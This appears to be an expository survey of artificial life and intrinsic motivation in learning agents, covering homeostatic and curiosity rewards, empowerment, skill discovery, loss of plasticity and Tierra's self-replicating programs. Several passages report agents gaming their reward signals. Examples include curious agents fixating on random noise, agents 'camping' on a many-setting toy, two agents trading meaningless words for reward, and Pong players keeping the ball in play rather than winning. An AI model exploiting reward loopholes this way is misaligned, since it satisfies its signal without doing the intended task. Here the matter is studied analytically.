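# Simulated drives and open-ended evolution in artificial agents

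## What drives, selection and open-endedness mean

Artificial life is the study of lifelike systems built in software, robots or test tubes. Artificial intelligence is mostly about building systems for tasks that people set. One idea falls between the two fields and has roots older than either. The idea is that machines will keep acquiring abilities nobody designed if they have something like motives, multiply with small differences and are left alone. The motive might be simulated hunger or curiosity. The machines might multiply inside a computer's memory, where a generation can take a fraction of a second.

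Researchers have run parts of this experiment since the 1950s. Understanding their results requires a few concepts from machine learning and evolutionary biology.

### Agents, rewards and drives

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, over and over. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. In a simple agent the policy can be a table of how likely each action is in each situation; in a modern one it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. More exactly, the algorithm tries to raise the expected value of a sum called the return:

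G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35 per cent as much. An agent trained this way can learn actions that bring a small loss now but a larger gain soon after. One common algorithm compares the agent's actual return with its predicted return, and makes actions that did better than predicted more probable.

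In discussing how to teach a machine, Turing (1950) defined a reward signal as one that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal as one that makes them less likely to recur. He added that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. The same is true of every "drive" and "motive" in this subject. Turing also noted that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of signals given. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that never reaches the end learns nothing.

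An intrinsic reward is one way round that problem. It is computed from the agent's own states and observations, without reference to success at a task that a designer scores. For a warehouse robot, a point for every parcel on the right shelf is an extrinsic reward, since somebody has to decide which shelf is right. A penalty that grows as the battery drains is intrinsic, and so is a bonus for every camera image that the robot failed to predict. Both are available at every step, whether or not the robot shelves a parcel. The term "intrinsic" describes the inputs to the calculation and doesn't imply that the machine chose its own aims, since an engineer still wrote the formula.

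A drive is any internal signal that makes an agent continue, stop or change what it is doing without a task from outside. The term is broader than intrinsic reward, which is a drive for an agent that learns. A fixed rule that sends a robot to its charger when its battery falls below 20 per cent is also a drive, though it involves no learning.

### Three conditions for evolution

Learning changes one agent during its lifetime. Evolution changes a population, and no member of the population need learn anything. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles:

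1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considered this perhaps the most cited summary of the conditions, but offered two formulations of his own.

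The list does not require DNA, only a correlation between parent and offspring, which Lewontin accepted could come from culture. It does not require a struggle over scarce food either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Nor does it require organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules in a solution of their building blocks, with occasional errors. When the solution contained a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If both started in equal amounts and grew unchecked at those rates for an hour, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than forty thousand to one. Without the substance, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

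A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, where the copies differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. These conditions are easy to meet, so program text, network weights or a list of parameters can serve as a genome, the information that an artificial organism passes to its offspring. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) distinguishes self-replication, which yields identical copies, from self-reproduction, in which copies can vary and pass on the variation. Christopher Langton's loops of 1984, patterns that copy themselves on a grid of cells, only self-replicate, but the evoloops derived from them in 1999 self-reproduce and evolved by natural selection.

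The three principles guarantee change only while they hold. Lewontin pointed out that in a population at equilibrium under selection, the fitness of parents no longer predicts the fitness of their offspring. Individuals still vary and inheritance still works, but selection no longer changes the population.

### Imposed and implicit selection

Suppose a city wants a better bus timetable and uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. The program starts with a hundred random timetables, each a list of departure times. A simulator calculates how long passengers wait under each timetable and how many buses it needs. The program discards the worst eighty, makes new lists by splicing the remaining ones together and shifting a few departures at random, and scores all the timetables again. This is called imposed selection because a designer, or a fixed test that a designer wrote,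 determines which variants are copied. The breeding steps don't depend on the numbers being departure times. As *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* explains, the external fitness function alone gives the genome its meaning. The same list of numbers could describe an aircraft wing if the scoring function were different.

Suppose a short program in a computer's memory finds its own first and last instructions, claims a free block of memory of the same length, copies itself there line by line, and starts the copy running. Occasionally it copies a line incorrectly. When memory fills up, the system deletes the oldest programs. Most copying errors break the program, but one might shorten it from 80 instructions to 60 and leave it working. The shorter version copies itself in about three-quarters of the time, so its copies soon take over the memory. This is implicit selection,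 in which nobody scores the programs and variants spread only because they survive and copy themselves better in their environment. Thomas Ray's Tierra is a well-known system that works this way.

*Creativity in Evolution* makes the same distinction between fitness that a modeller defines from outside and natural selection that arises when organisms compete for memory or processor time. It classes many co-evolutionary experiments as imposed selection because the organisms compete at a game the experimenter set and cannot develop a new one, even though they are each other's opponents and the standard rises as they improve. Implicit selection also always involves some design, since someone chose the instruction set, the error rate and the rule for deleting old programs, and those choices determine what it takes to do well.

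### Where the idea comes from

The first well-known account of selection acting on machines is *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler's letter of 13 June 1863 to the editor of The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals. He wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In modern terms this selection was imposed, because buyers did the selecting. Butler recognised that the analogy broke down because machines depended on people "for even the continuance of their species", and would do so until they had reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine. He expected future machines to surpass humanity but to have no drives, remaining perfectly calm and without ambition or wants.

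The reproductive organs came on paper in 1948. John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, faced an apparent regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a description of itself; the copy needs the description as well; so it seems that the description must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. His design has three parts and an instruction:

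- A is a constructor. Given an instruction that describes any machine, it builds that machine.
- B is a copier. Given an instruction, it duplicates it without interpreting it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine, then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine, and releases the result.

A, B and C together form a machine called D, which is given an instruction that describes D. A reads the instruction and builds a second D. B then copies the instruction, and C inserts the copy into the new machine. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the same description in two ways, first following it and then copying it. Von Neumann remarked that the instruction functions roughly like a gene.

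He then extended the instruction to describe D plus some other device F, so that the machine reproduces and also builds F. A random change in the part of the instruction that describes D will usually be fatal, but a change in the part that describes F leaves a machine that still reproduces and builds something slightly different. Its offspring inherit the difference.

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get automata complex enough to solve hard practical problems. In 1949 lectures, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he defined "complication" as "the potentiality to do things", which is close to what people now call capability. Living things have become more complicated over generations, but machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, which suggests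 that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann concluded that machines can build only simpler machines until they reach a critical size, which he guessed was millions of elementary parts. Beyond that size, they can build machines more capable than themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

This argument concerns what is possible and gives no reason to expect F to improve. A machine that carries F has a longer instruction to copy and an extra device to build, so under implicit selection a mutant that drops F should, other things being equal, reproduce sooner and crowd out the rest. Useful work survives in such a population only if it helps the machine reproduce or if somebody selects for it.

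Turing combined learning and selection in one scheme. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the builder would make one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared the method to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than natural evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a mutation to fix it.

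Turing described two loops, rewards within a lifetime and selection across versions, with a person in charge of both. The proposal to let machines evolve unsupervised removes that person from both. Turing's question of whether a machine could be made "supercritical" also applies to machines evolved this way. He compared minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a small pile, the reaction soon dies out, but in a pile above critical size it continues. He thought most minds are like the small pile and produce less than one idea for each one they receive.

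### Novelty and capability

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling into a stable state or a cycle. This working definition is close to Tim Taylor's from 1999, which *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists alongside several others. Some of the others require complexity to rise indefinitely, and the field has no agreed measure for any of them. Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* names the Earth's biosphere as the only system known to qualify.

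The word "adaptive" excludes systems that merely keep producing new things. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple system by Hintze that produces new entities for as long as it runs. The entities are all different but statistically much alike, as are the outputs of a random-number generator. Packard and colleagues report that biologists who study innovation count a novelty as an innovation only if it changes a trait qualitatively and raises fitness.

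Even adaptive novelty differs from capability growth, which is rising performance on a range of tasks, judged by a measure that the evolving system does not set. Either can occur without the other. Spiegelman's resistant RNA was new and adaptive, but it had an advantage only while the inhibitor was present. The bus timetable improves by a measure that passengers would recognise, but the process ends with one good timetable and produces nothing of a new kind.

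Nils Aall Barricelli, the first person to evolve organisms in a computer, ran into both questions. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he began on graph paper with a row of squares in which each whole number copied itself a set distance to the left or right, and collisions produced mutations. The system had reproduction, variation and inheritance, but it adapted only until it reached a stable state. He wrote that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby, and from 1953 he ran the new version on a computer at Princeton. Cooperating clusters formed, and over thousands of generations one dominant species followed another. When he set successful species against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive, though this finding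 applies only to survival as his simulation defined it.

Around 1960, Barricelli tried an external test, using a board game called Tac Tix to decide which cluster got a contested square. In several runs, the share of clusters that could play with any skill rose. Results varied between runs, and in at least one, a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's progress.

### Four claims

The proposal that motivated, self-copying machines would keep gaining abilities contains four separate claims. Each needs its own test.

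1. **Drives sustain learning within a lifetime.** An agent with intrinsic rewards goes on acquiring skills when no task requires them. To test this, switch evolution off, run a single agent for a long time and see whether new skills keep coming. The claim fails if the agent satisfies its drive and idles, or finds some cheap way to trigger the reward for ever.
2. **Selection sustains novelty across generations.** Here the test needs a population whose members do not learn, left running until new adaptive forms stop appearing or the computing budget gives out. Barricelli's plain numbers failed it quickly.
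3. **Drives and selection together do more than either alone.** Ackley and Littman (1992) combined the two early on, in a simulated ecosystem whose inhabitants evolved over generations and learned during their lives. Building the combination does not settle the claim. That takes a comparison with learning alone, evolution alone and neither, on equal computing time.
4. **The result is useful capability.** Somebody has to take the evolved agents out of their world and try them on tasks that played no part in their selection. A population could satisfy the first three claims for ever and fail here, by growing endlessly more ingenious at staying alive in a computer's memory.

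## Internal drives from bodily needs, curiosity and self-set goals

An agent with no assigned task still needs a reward signal to learn from. Designers have based this signal on the state of the agent's body, how well the agent predicts or controls what it observes, or its success at goals it sets for itself. The choice largely determines what the agent learns and when it stops learning.

### Hunger as a distance

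Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. Another point, the set point, marks the ideal value of every variable. The drive D is a distance between the two:

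D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and the constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its ideal. The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For a robot whose only internal variable is energy, with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the energy deficit. A meal that cuts the deficit from 6 to 3 lowers the drive from 36 to 9, giving a reward of 27. A second meal of the same size brings the robot to its set point and gives a reward of 9. A third would overshoot the set point by 3 and give a reward of −9. The formula therefore rewards a meal more when the robot is hungrier and punishes overeating, without a separate rule for either.

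Needs can also interfere with each other. With n = 4 and m = 2, a robot that is only hungry gets the same rewards as before. If it also has a thirst deficit of 6, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, and the first meal lowers it to √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1. The meal now earns 13.8 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin link this effect to experiments in which depriving an animal of one thing weakens its appetite for another. They suggest that evolution could have tuned the constants and the set points.

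A hungry agent gains nothing by starving first and eating later, even though food is more rewarding when it is hungrier. If the robot lets its deficit grow from 6 to 12, it loses 108, and eating its way back to zero then earns 144. The total is 36, the same as it would have earned by eating at once. Without discounting, any two routes between the same internal states earn the same total, even if one passes close to death. With γ at 0.9, the later reward counts for only 129.6, so the detour earns 21.6 while the direct route still earns 36. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, in general, if γ is below 1, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

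The simulated agents also avoided extreme states without experiencing them. One agent started 30 units from its set point, didn't know which actions helped, and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units. Early on it moved at random, and random steps seldom go far in one direction before turning back. When it returned to a state where it had already lost reward by moving outward, it was less likely to move outward again.

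*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour when Yoshida and colleagues tried it. A fixed reward is the same size whether the robot is full or starving.

The scheme's weak point is how the animal measures a food's benefit. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates the benefit from taste and smell, long before digestion. This estimate determines the reward, even when it differs from the nutrients' actual effect on the body. On this account, animals seek saccharin because it tastes as if it will reduce hunger, although it doesn't. Conversely, in an experiment that the model reproduces, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach. The proof that reward-seeking keeps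 the body stable holds only while the estimates are unbiased.

Even with perfect sensors, homeostatic reward mainly leads an agent to maintain itself. A robot has to keep recharging, but once it has found a reliable charger, it can make the same trip every day. It then has a reason to learn something new only if the charger moves or stops working.

### A separate learner for each need

A combined drive reduces all the agent's needs to one number. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested giving each need its own network instead. The agent moved around a small grid with four resources, each most plentiful at a different corner. It saw the nine cells around it and its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5 with a set point of 5, fell by 0.004 per step, and rose when the agent stood where the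 matching resource was. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

One version had a single network trained on the combined reward. The modular version had four smaller networks, each trained on the reward from only one level. At every step, each network rated the four possible moves, and the agent normally took the move with the highest summed rating. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so size does not explain the modular agent's better performance.

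The single network needed a long initial period of random movement to do well, but the modular agent matched or beat its best results with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others: while hunger determines the route, the thirst network receives input from places it would not have led the agent to. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, whereas the modular agent kept them steady.

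A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and kept performing well as the number of needs grew. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the design as a set of sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. This design helps an agent learn to meet its needs faster and more robustly, but gives it nothing further to do once it has found the four corners and a good route between them.

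### Curiosity and the noise trap

A curious agent gets its reward from learning itself. It carries a world model, which is a network that predicts the next observation from the present one and the action taken. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's error:

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

Here s is the current observation, a is the action, f(s, a) is the prediction and s′ is what followed. When the model outputs probabilities instead of a single prediction, the usual measure is surprise, −log₂ p(s′). An outcome to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits of surprise.

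Jürgen Schmidhuber published work on rewards of this kind in 1991. In the same year he introduced an alternative called learning progress, which pays for improvement in the prediction instead of for error:

r = log₂ p(s′ | model after learning) − log₂ p(s′ | model before learning)

The difference matters as soon as the world contains noise. Suppose a robot shares a room with a cupboard and a screen. The cupboard always holds the same one of eight objects, and the screen shows one of eight pictures at random. At the start the model gives every object and every picture a probability of 1/8. After one look in the cupboard it gives the right object a probability of 1/2, and after another it is certain. Its predictions for the screen stay at 1/8, because no better prediction exists. The rewards, in bits, are:

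| Look | Surprise: cupboard | Surprise: screen | Progress: cupboard | Progress: screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after 100 looks | 4 | 300 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that maximises surprise will keep watching a screen of random noise, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that maximises learning progress ignores the screen, since its predictions of the noise don't improve. It explores things it can learn about, such as the contents of a cupboard, until it has nothing more to learn from them.

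Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* Expected surprise equals the information that an observation gives about how the environment works, plus the noise that would remain even if the agent already knew everything about the environment. Learning never reduces this noise. They also trained policies on the board game Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden code of coloured pegs from the feedback on each guess. In the ordinary game, the surprise-driven policy came close to the best possible result. They then replaced pegs of one colour with random ones before scoring each guess. The surprise-driven policy learned less about the code than a policy that guessed at random, while policies that maximised measures of learning progress still did well.

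Learning progress also has practical problems. A network that has just trained on a picture from a random sequence usually gives that picture a slightly higher probability, so a naive calculation shows a little progress even in noise. Averaging errors over many observations, or testing the model on later ones, reduces the problem. Progress can also be near zero on something learnable that is still too hard, and the agent will then ignore it.

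Another remedy is to filter what the agent sees. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes training a network to predict which action led from one observation to the next. The features it uses mostly concern things the agent can influence, so they leave out a flickering screen, which then causes no surprise. This works less well if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change what is on the screen.

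Belikov also points out that some measures of information gain can still reward an agent for learning the present state of the world rather than its rules. For example, each throw of a fair die provides about 2.6 bits, because the agent didn't know which face was up before it looked. The agent could therefore keep earning reward by throwing the die forever, without learning anything about how dice behave.

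### Curious robots and game players

In the best-known early test of learning progress, *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues put a real Sony robot dog on a play mat with toys it could bite or hit. Its control system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, divided the robot's experience into regions, such as biting while facing a certain toy. For each region, it kept a separate predictor and a record of that predictor's recent errors. It mostly chose actions from the region where errors were falling fastest, and occasionally chose at random.

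This rule makes the robot move on to new regions without outside direction. Once it has learned to predict a region, its errors there stop falling and it no longer favors that region. Nor does it favor regions where errors stay high without falling. As a result, the robot concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Oudeyer and colleagues report that its activities grew more complex in a developmental sequence that nobody had programmed. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) describes the mechanism in more detail. The experiment cannot show whether the sequence would have continued, because the robot had only a play mat with a few toys, and there was a limited amount to learn about them.

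Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried plain prediction error on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2019). They trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games, and never gave them the score. In many games the score rose anyway. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, hitting more bricks produces patterns that are harder to predict. Losing sends the agent back to an opening screen it already predicts well, so an agent that only seeks surprise has a reason to avoid losing.

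This is weaker evidence for general ability than it looks, because game designers usually reward progress with new things to see, which makes curiosity a good stand-in for the score. When curiosity and the score favored different behavior, the agents followed curiosity. Two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play instead of trying to win. In a maze, an agent took far longer to learn the way through when the researchers added a television that showed random pictures and let the agent change the channel.

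### Control as a reward

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. Formally, it is the channel capacity from the agent's action A to the following state S′:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the next state gives about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices in state s. Belikov describes a robot that can move up, down, left or right on an open grid. Each move leads to a different cell, so anyone who sees where the robot ended up knows which move it made. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, the two moves into the walls leave it where it was, so only three outcomes are possible and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, its empowerment is 1 bit.

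An agent that maximises empowerment therefore tends to keep its options open. The noisy screen adds nothing to its empowerment, since no action affects which picture appears. But an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss its own influence. Belikov describes an environment where the agent sees 0 after its first action and, after its second, sees whether the two actions differed. Neither action has a visible effect on its own, so one-step empowerment is zero at both steps, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

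The corresponding trap for an agent rewarded for control is a toy with many settings. A switch with a thousand positions offers nearly 10 bits of perfectly reliable control at every step, so the agent may keep playing with it, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A second agent can make the problem worse. If one agent picks a random word from a shared vocabulary of 1,024 and the other reliably repeats it, the first has 10 bits of control over what it will hear next. The two can take turns indefinitely and both collect a high reward, though the words mean nothing.

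### Curiosity inside a model's context

Computing learning progress in its original form takes a lot of computation, because the world model has to train on each new observation before its improvement can be measured. Large sequence models, such as language models, can pick up a pattern from examples in their input and use it immediately, without any change to their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether this ability, called in-context learning, can replace the training step.

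They trained a sequence model on histories collected with random actions in many environments, then froze it. A separate policy learned which actions to take in a new environment from the same family. The policy's reward for each observation was how much that observation improved the model's prediction of everything that came later, compared with its prediction when the observation was masked. For example, if the later observations carry 20 bits of surprise with the observation in the context and 26 bits with it masked, the reward is 6 bits.

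This worked when each trial was independent of the last, as in Mastermind. In another test, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function on a chequerboard where half the squares gave noisier readings. The new reward led it to the less noisy squares, and it did as well as a policy trained directly on the final measure of success. A policy rewarded for surprise went to the noisy squares, and its measure of success fell during training even as its reward rose.

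More worryingly, Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the true information gain in all environments where each state leads into the next, as it does for any robot that moves about. In these environments, their own reward contains an extra term, so the agent can be rewarded for an observation merely because it helps to predict the next moment, even if it reveals nothing new about how the world works.

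Elmoznino and colleagues also used purpose-built sequence models and environments whose structure was known in advance. Large general models often give probabilities that don't match the evidence in their input, which would distort a reward computed from those probabilities. With in-context learning, predictions improve less and less as the context grows, and the context has a fixed maximum length. That limit also applies to language-model agents left to run without a task. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that updating the weights periodically may be needed to store what the model has learned.

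### Agents that set their own goals

*Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* reports Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between knowledge-based and competence-based motives. Knowledge-based motives, such as prediction error and learning progress, measure how well an agent models its surroundings, while competence-based motives measure how well it can bring about a chosen result. According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, competence-based systems often estimate the probability of reaching a goal, and the motive is strong when that probability is low or rising.

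The system in *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* shows how an agent can find goals, choose among them and practise them:

1. The agent groups its observations into clusters, and each cluster becomes a state it can try to reach.
2. It trains a set of skill modules to reach those states, concentrating on the modules that are improving fastest.
3. When the reward for improvement has dropped below 0.1 in every module, it runs an exploration module, which uses the existing skills to get to new places.
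4. The new observations shift the clusters, so the skills need retraining and the agent returns to practice.

In one run with four skill modules, the agent had reached state 15 by episode 10 and practised until episode 30. It then explored and reached state 17 in the next episode. After more practice, it explored again and reached state 20, the far end of its world, at episode 57. It had mastered its skills again by episode 75. A self-motivated learner should show this pattern, in which each round of practice makes the next discovery possible.

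Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a more general selection rule. An agent that simply picks the goal with the highest expected reward will pick the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman has it pick the goal with the highest expected prediction error instead:

U = V − V̂

V is the discounted reward the agent would collect by pursuing the goal, with a reward of 1 for each moment at the goal state, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. Suppose a robot is choosing among three goals. It can already open a drawer, and V and V̂ are both 0.9, so U is 0. It cannot touch the ceiling and doesn't expect to, so U is also 0. For opening a door, V̂ is 0.3 but V is 0.8, so U is 0.5. The robot selects the door, learns to open it, and updates its estimate. U then falls to 0, and the robot selects another goal.

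A robot can't easily cheat this rule by declaring every state wonderful, because it would soon expect every state to be wonderful and its prediction errors would vanish. However, choosing goals by U requires the robot to forecast V before it has learned it, so it must somehow anticipate where it will do better than it expects. Gershman's case is theoretical, supported by parallels with human psychology. He concludes that such an agent would keep choosing goals it doesn't yet know how to reach, and calls this truly open-ended learning. That conclusion seems too strong for a world with a fixed set of reachable goals, because U is 0 for all of them once the estimates are accurate. Gershman also describes a mixed rule that gives some weight to ordinary reward, under which the agent settles into collecting reward when most of the errors are gone.

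Other systems don't choose among goals but learn skills that differ from one another. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") gives the policy a skill number at the start of each episode. A second network guesses the number from the states the agent visits, and the policy gets a higher reward when the guess is confident and correct. With eight equally likely skills, a guess at chance level gives no reward, and a certain, correct guess gives 3 bits. Belikov describes how an agent at the centre of a disc can divide it into slices and take a small step into a different slice for each skill. This makes the skills perfectly distinguishable even though the agent barely moves.

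Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, replaced the guessing game with a direct measure of diversity. It gives the effective number of different skills in a set, from 1 if they are all alike to n if all n are distinct. Eight untrained skills scored 2.646 because their paths largely overlapped, while eight trained with an earlier method that rewards distinguishability scored 7.617. In Lintunen's system, the agent repeatedly picks one of its skills uniformly at random, follows it for a fixed number of steps, and receives the diversity of the whole set as its reward. A person still decides how many skills there are and what makes two of them similar. Measuring similarity by direction made the skills fan out around the origin, while measuring it by the area each path covered made them differ in how widely they spread.

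### Why the learning fades

Curiosity rewards fade partly because an agent rewarded for information about a fixed environment cannot, on average, earn more total reward than its initial uncertainty. Mastermind with six colours and four pegs has 1,296 possible codes, so finding the right one yields log₂ 1,296, or about 10.3 bits, however many rounds the agent plays. A richer world raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Curiosity continues to produce reward only if the environment keeps producing something new to learn. Belikov makes the same point about intrinsic objectives in general, arguing that an agent that has found a limited family of rewarding behaviours may cycle among them indefinitely.

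The traps described above make this worse, because an agent can satisfy its signal long before it has learned everything available. The toy with a thousand settings and the skills that differ by one small step both give high rewards for very little ability. Belikov thinks no change to the agent is likely to solve this for rewards based on information, so he proposes changing the environment to give agents a limited store of energy. As energy runs low, their movements become weaker and more erratic, and they lose control over what happens next. An agent that values control then has a reason to leave its toy and find food, even without a separate reward for eating.

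This sensible idea would combine curiosity with something like hunger, but Belikov offers it as a plan for experiments and has no results so far. Even if it works, the agent might end up alternating between the food and the toy. He hopes competitors would disturb such routines, but notes that they could also divide the territory and each keep its own toy.

The last problem is that a standard neural network might stop learning even if the environment never ran out of novelty and the reward had no loopholes. Long training on changing data can leave a network less able to learn than a fresh one, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. One cause is that some units end up outputting zero for every input. Training adjusts a unit's incoming weights according to how its output affects the error, so a unit stuck at zero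 gets no adjustment and may never recover.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured how a network's ability to learn new tasks declines. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It classified 89 per cent of images correctly on an early task and 77 per cent on the 2,000th, which is about what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, so the drop came from the network's earlier training. This problem is especially serious for curious agents, because their reward keeps steering them towards data they have not yet fitted.

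It is also the most tractable of the three problems. Dohare and colleagues changed the training method to continually reset a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, and the network kept learning through the whole series of tasks. But the researchers supplied every new task.

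## Self-replicating programs and what they evolved

Programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory let researchers study selection apart from learning. The programs never learn, so any ability their ancestor lacked must come from copying errors and selection.

### Tierra: memory as space, processor time as energy

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra to see whether one simple replicator could give rise to a diverse community. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray compared processor time to the energy that living things get from the sun, and memory to the space they live in. Both are limited, so programs compete for them.

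Tierra is a simulated computer. Ray worried that programs evolving in a real machine's code could turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. Almost any random change to real machine code also breaks the program. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions and uses no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the system searches nearby memory for the nearest complementary pattern, which may be inside another program.

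A run proceeds as follows:

1. Ray places one hand-written program, the ancestor, in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. The ancestor is 80 instructions long and can do nothing except copy itself.
2. The ancestor works out its length from the patterns that mark its beginning and end, then copies itself into a free block of memory. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Every copy gets its own simulated processor.
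3. The system gives every program a slice of processor time in turn. If all slices are equal, short programs have an advantage. If slices are proportional to length, size alone makes no difference.
4. The system flips about one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate, and sometimes carries out an instruction slightly wrongly.
5. When memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that cause errors move up, so old and faulty programs tend to go first.

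After about 400,000 steps, the ancestor's roughly 375 descendants fill the memory. From then on, each new program must take the space of an old one.

### Parasites, resistance and shrinking genomes

A flipped bit cannot change a program's length directly, but it can make the program miscalculate its length. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. Flipping one bit can turn the first pattern into the second. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine.

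These offspring cannot reproduce alone. However, Tierra only stops programs from overwriting each other, and lets them run each other's code. A 45-instruction program near an intact one can therefore use its neighbour's copying routine. When short programs have the advantage, this parasite outcompetes its host. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run, and other programs then evolved in response:

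| Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor copies itself without help |
| 45 | The parasite runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Some programs of this length copy themselves and resist the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A new parasite overcomes that resistance |
| 80 | A mutant of the ancestor takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | A "social" program copies itself only beside similar programs |
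| 27 | A cheater intercepts the processor as it passes between social programs |

The mutant that takes over parasites' processors differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the mutant's copying routine, the routine loads the mutant's location and length into the parasite's processor and never returns control. From then on, the processor makes copies of the mutant. This drives the parasites extinct and leaves a community of close relatives, where a program can save space by relying on a neighbour to pass its jumps along. That is how the 61-instruction programs became shorter than the ancestor, and the cheaters then exploit this reliance on neighbours.

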